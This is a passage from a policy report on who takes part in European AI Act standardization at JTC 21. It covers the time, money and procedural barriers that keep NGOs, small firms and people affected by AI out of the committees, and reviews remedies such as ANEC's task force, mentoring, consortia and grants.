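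The rules on who takes part may change. Adach (2026) reported in October, in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, that the Commission had proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standardization. Parliament and the member states could use it to require experts to disclose their employers and clients, which would settle the argument over the 143 names.

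## What keeps NGOs, small firms and affected people out, and what lets them in

Requiring experts to disclose their employers would show who is missing from JTC 21 but would not bring anyone in. The committee is already formally open, but according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), academics and civil society take little part, often because they lack resources or do not know about the process.

### Civil society

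Taking part requires time above all. In *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, Galvagna (2023) interviewed seven people with experience of standardization. One of them, Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC, found that each standard took between two and ten hours a month, with the most time needed when the drafters were settling comments. JTC 21 had about 35 pieces of work under way in early 2025, according to *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025). At Saint-Aubin's rate, following all of them would take 70 to 350 hours a month, or roughly half a job to two full-time jobs.

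Participants also have to attend meetings consistently. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC told Galvagna that some national consumer groups had lost their good standing by missing meetings, and their standards bodies then disregarded their contributions. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress said that a newcomer who misses one meeting may no longer understand the proposal under discussion.

An NGO can try to avoid the national bodies by becoming a liaison organisation, which may attend and comment but not vote. To qualify, it needs member organisations in at least four countries. To become an Annex III organisation, it needs mandates from organisations in two-thirds of EU member states. Of the civil society groups Galvagna asked at a workshop, fewer than a quarter met the four-country rule and none met the two-thirds rule.

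Galvagna's interviews date from spring 2022, when JTC 21 had barely started. Gornet had better access for *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025). She joined the French standards body, attended meetings of one JTC 21 working group, and interviewed 16 of the committee's experts with Hélène Herman. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money. A team can divide the working groups among its members and send a substitute when someone is ill, whereas an NGO with one expert has to choose which drafts to follow.

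Gornet's interviewees also said that nobody helps newcomers at their first meeting, and that people talk in acronyms and document numbers. ISO, IEC, their joint committee and CEN-CENELEC each use a slightly different vocabulary. Some people come once and never return. One expert used to cite sources in proposals until a colleague warned that opponents would search them for something to discredit the text. That advice must seem strange to academics and campaigners, whose main asset is often evidence.

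*A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) reports broad agreement that standardization processes are hard to understand and that AI standardization is short of experts. Experienced industry experts, however, defended the procedures as mature and blamed colleagues who ignore them.

Those who stay may see little of their work in the final text. Saint-Aubin commented on a 60-page standard and found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that six years of work on another standard changed one line. David Filip of Huawei, who led the ISO group on AI trustworthiness, told Galvagna that even industry experts are lucky to get one to three lines into a finished standard. An industry expert may therefore get about as much text into a standard as any other expert, but a company with ten experts gets more lines in.

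Counting lines also misses influence at the start of a project. Filip credited Saint-Aubin with helping to shape his group's plan of work. Ansgar Koene of Ernst & Young chaired a group writing a standard on algorithmic bias for IEEE, an engineers' association. He said participants without a computer science background prompted the standard's annexes on cultural norms and on the law in different countries. In both cases, these contributors were involved long before a public enquiry would have let outsiders comment.

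The best recent attempt to get more people in early is ANEC's task force on AI and consumers, described on its *Ongoing and past projects* page. A grant from the European AI & Society Fund paid for nine consumer experts from eight countries, including Austria. They met in Brussels in April 2025, received training, and talked to officials from the Commission's AI Office and the CEN-CENELEC management centre. The plan was for them to follow the standardization work at national and European level for the rest of the year. As part of that project, ANEC also trained civil society groups on fundamental rights and the AI Act standards in October, and produced a checklist for judging drafts at the enquiry stage.

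ANEC reports these activities but no change to the text of a standard. This is weak evidence that they failed, because the drafts were confidential and mostly unfinished. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that only about fifteen people are really active across all the working groups. If that is right, nine more people could make a large difference, provided they have time to attend. The checklist is likely to achieve less, because comments at the enquiry may now come too late to change the text.

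Money would not solve everything. Giovannini once asked a coalition of fifteen civil society groups working on AI policy how to reword the Act's ambiguous requirements, and none replied. Training may help. After Towers organised a session with ETUC, several of her colleagues became interested enough to attend a workshop on standards.

Wazir has given NGOs technical help with using data and AI through data4good and her work for Amnesty International Italy, but her fellowship reports and slides contain no proposal for bringing NGOs into standardization committees.

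### Small firms

Wazir's statements about SMEs address their need for standards they can follow without a compliance department, not their access to the committees that write the standards. In her StandICT.eu reports, she draws on her experience co-founding a start-up and working with other SMEs on research projects, and stresses "the importance of clear and simple guidelines" for firms that cannot research compliance methods themselves.

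Wazir made a similar case in her slides of July 2024. On a slide about the challenges for SMEs, she includes the questions "Is this about my product?" and "What exactly has to be done?", and calls for something clear, simple and effective. On the next slide, she presents standards as part of the answer, for instance on testing and on who is responsible for what. Her firm, leiwand.ai, also worked with Plattform Industrie 4.0 in 2022 and 2023 on a publicly funded project called "Roadmap for Trustworthy AI Made Simple". If standards became simple, small firms would need fewer consultants, so her request runs partly against her firm's commercial interest.

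JTC 21 has found it hard to keep its standards simple. Its experts planned a single "trustworthiness framework" as an entry point to the AI Act's requirements, partly so that small companies would not have to read dozens of standards. By the time of Gornet's interviews, the draft contained hundreds of requirements.

Kilian and colleagues asked 23 European organisations what compliance might cost. The organisations had five to 4,000 staff and included the AI companies Mistral and Helsing. Typical answers were about €100,000 a year for dedicated staff, plus 10 to 20% of managers' time, and some legal technology firms reported €200,000 to €300,000. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, gives about €200,000 as the starting point for SMEs. These figures are uncertain because no AI Act standard was final at the time. The study's publishers, the German AI Association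 and the General Catalyst Institute, represent companies and investors, and Kilian runs a firm that tests AI systems. Kilian and colleagues used the figures to argue for later deadlines, which the EU has since granted.

Only a small fraction of the organisations took an active part in standardization. Most of the small and medium-sized ones said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly" because they lacked resources and knowledge. Several said that the process favours large corporations.

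Marcher and Petzlberger found similar obstacles in an earlier Austrian study, *Standards und Normen im Bereich Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), written for KMU Forschung Austria, a research institute that specialises in SMEs. They concluded that taking part requires time, staff, technical skill and knowledge of the institutions, but lets a firm learn early what is coming and meet others in its field. They interviewed five experts from organisations such as Austrian Standards and Plattform Industrie 4.0, who know the committees well, but no small firms deciding whether to join. The experts recommended workshops in companies, a national roadshow and public funding.

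One of Gornet's interviewees runs an SME and spends about 300 hours a year on a working group. That is roughly 3.5% of everyone's working time in a company of five people, but a negligible share in a company of 4,000. The owner still thinks the work is worthwhile. Once other companies saw that the firm was helping to write the rules, "the balance of power changed between us and the big groups", and the firm could offer to help them comply.

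This return is available mainly to firms that sell compliance advice or products built around the standard. A five-person company that makes scheduling software for dentists would spend the same 300 hours and get little business from them. So it may be rational for most small firms to stay away, even though together they would benefit from a standard written with them in mind. The small-business organisation SBS exists partly to solve this problem. Companies in the Kilian study also suggested forming consortia. Ten firms giving 30 hours each could match the SME owner's effort.

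In October 2021, Wazir and Martina Paul explained the international standards system at an online event for Austrian companies. The event aimed to help companies take an active part in committees, according to Plattform Industrie 4.0 Österreich's *Online-Veranstaltung „vertrauenswürdige KI“* (2021). Karl Grün of Austrian Standards told them that, besides the route through a national committee, a few other bodies, including IEEE's standards association, accept even one-person companies directly. Joining directly is easier, but ANEC warns that it gives only indirect influence on the AI Act standards.

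### People affected by AI systems

Someone rejected by a hiring system may not know that software was involved, let alone that a committee is writing a standard for it. NGOs can speak for only some of these people. Galvagna points out that under the Annex III system, a standard for AI in schools would have guaranteed input from an environmental group but not from students. She recommends adding categories that match the rights and policy areas the AI Act covers, such as education and privacy.

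Even where an NGO exists, affected people are several steps removed from the draft standard. ETUC emails documents to national trade unions and collects their comments, then its delegate takes a position to the working group. ANEC advises organisations without technical staff to hire an expert to represent them. A warehouse worker's complaint about a scheduling system would have to pass through several people, each of whom would have to judge whether it matters.

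It is also hard to know whose experience is relevant. Adam Leon Smith, a British delegate to JTC 21, told Galvagna that an expert on homelessness would be useful for a banking standard, whereas an expert on voting rights might not be. But most of JTC 21's standards apply to every sector, so they could affect almost anyone, and there is no obvious group to consult. Gornet proposes standards for specific uses instead, mainly because they could contain more precise requirements. They would also make it easier to identify whom to consult.

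The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) has tried to involve affected people directly in building AI systems, though not in writing standards. It developed its Framework for Meaningful Engagement between 2022 and 2025 with SocietyInside and more than 300 individuals and groups. The framework requires a purpose that goes beyond the developer's interests, and a fair process that brings in a range of people early enough to influence decisions. Developers must also tell participants what became of their contributions.

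ECNL's *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* describes two trials. One, with the social media platform Discord, concerned tools for keeping teenagers safe. In the other, Amsterdam invited residents to help design "scan bikes", which use image recognition in public spaces. ECNL reports that the residents' involvement led to concrete changes in the system and more trust in the city's willingness to act on feedback. However, ECNL is reporting on its own project and does not specify the changes.

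Amsterdam had one product and could change it, whereas JTC 21 writes for thousands of products, needs consensus among many countries, and keeps its drafts confidential. It would therefore find it hard to tell participants how it had used their advice. But affected people might not need to attend drafting meetings. A working group could ask patients or job applicants at the start which errors they consider worst, which would take each person an afternoon instead of 300 hours a year. It could then publish the question and the answers without releasing a draft.

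According to *Rania Wazir, PhD*, Wazir hopes to open up the field to "researchers and practitioners", the people who study and build AI. Most people affected by AI systems are neither. Plattform Industrie 4.0 Österreich's summary of the 2021 event reports her saying that AI is neither objective nor neutral, because people decide which kinds to develop and what they should do. That is a reason to care about who builds AI, and the same argument applies to who writes standards, although the summary does not record her applying it to them.

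The Austrian experts whom Marcher and Petzlberger interviewed described standards experts as mostly male and rather old, and wanted more women, younger people and people from migrant families. Several of Gornet's 16 interviewees, only three of whom were women, also said that men are over-represented. Role models such as Wazir may help a little. Ronke Babajide interviewed her for the podcast *Women In Technology Spotlight* and mentions Wazir's work in standards bodies in the episode notes.

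But a committee could become younger and more female without gaining anyone who represents the people its standards affect. This would happen if, for example, the new member were a 30-year-old woman whom Microsoft pays to attend.

### Could others follow Wazir's route?

Wazir went from self-employed newcomer to editor of an international standard within four years. StandICT.eu lists three of her funded projects, on evaluating language systems, on data quality and bias, and on prEN 18283. She writes that she also learned from more experienced standards experts and feels it is now "my turn to give back".

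People often enter standardization with an insider's help. Four of Gornet's 16 interviewees had joined because someone already involved suggested it, and one had brought in about fifteen others. This route depends on knowing the right person. Experts also admitted to recruiting people who share their views, because allies give them more weight in negotiations, so newcomers who disagree with them may be less likely to be invited. StandICT.eu runs a mentoring programme for SMEs that depends less on personal contacts, and Kilian and colleagues want standards bodies to assign an experienced guide to each newcomer.

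Grants are harder to extend to everyone. Kilian and colleagues put StandICT.eu's funding at €2.925 million, spread over nine calls in two years. At €100,000 a year for a full-time expert, this would pay for about 15 people to cover all information technology, not just AI. Part-time fellowships like Wazir's reach more people, but each fellow has to find the rest of the money elsewhere. Galvagna recommends giving more of these grants to people from civil society. She found that a call for applications mentioned privacy and justice but not fundamental rights in general, and that the website wrongly suggested that work at CEN-CENELEC did not qualify.

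Wazir also had advantages that a grant can't provide. She has a doctorate in mathematics, and as a freelancer she could decide how to spend her hours. Her firm can now show clients the committee work as evidence of its expertise. Another data scientist or a small AI consultancy could probably do much the same, but we can't judge their chances from her success, because people who gave up after one confusing meeting don't get profiled.

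An NGO can take this route only if a funder pays for most of it, since a consumer group cannot recover the cost from clients. A standard takes two to five years, and Galvagna's interviewees expected AI standards to need closer to five. ANEC's project with the Mercator Foundation ran from 2022 to 2024, and ANEC announced its task force for a single year. An expert with such short funding may have to leave just as the committee starts to resolve comments, the stage that Saint-Aubin found took the most time.
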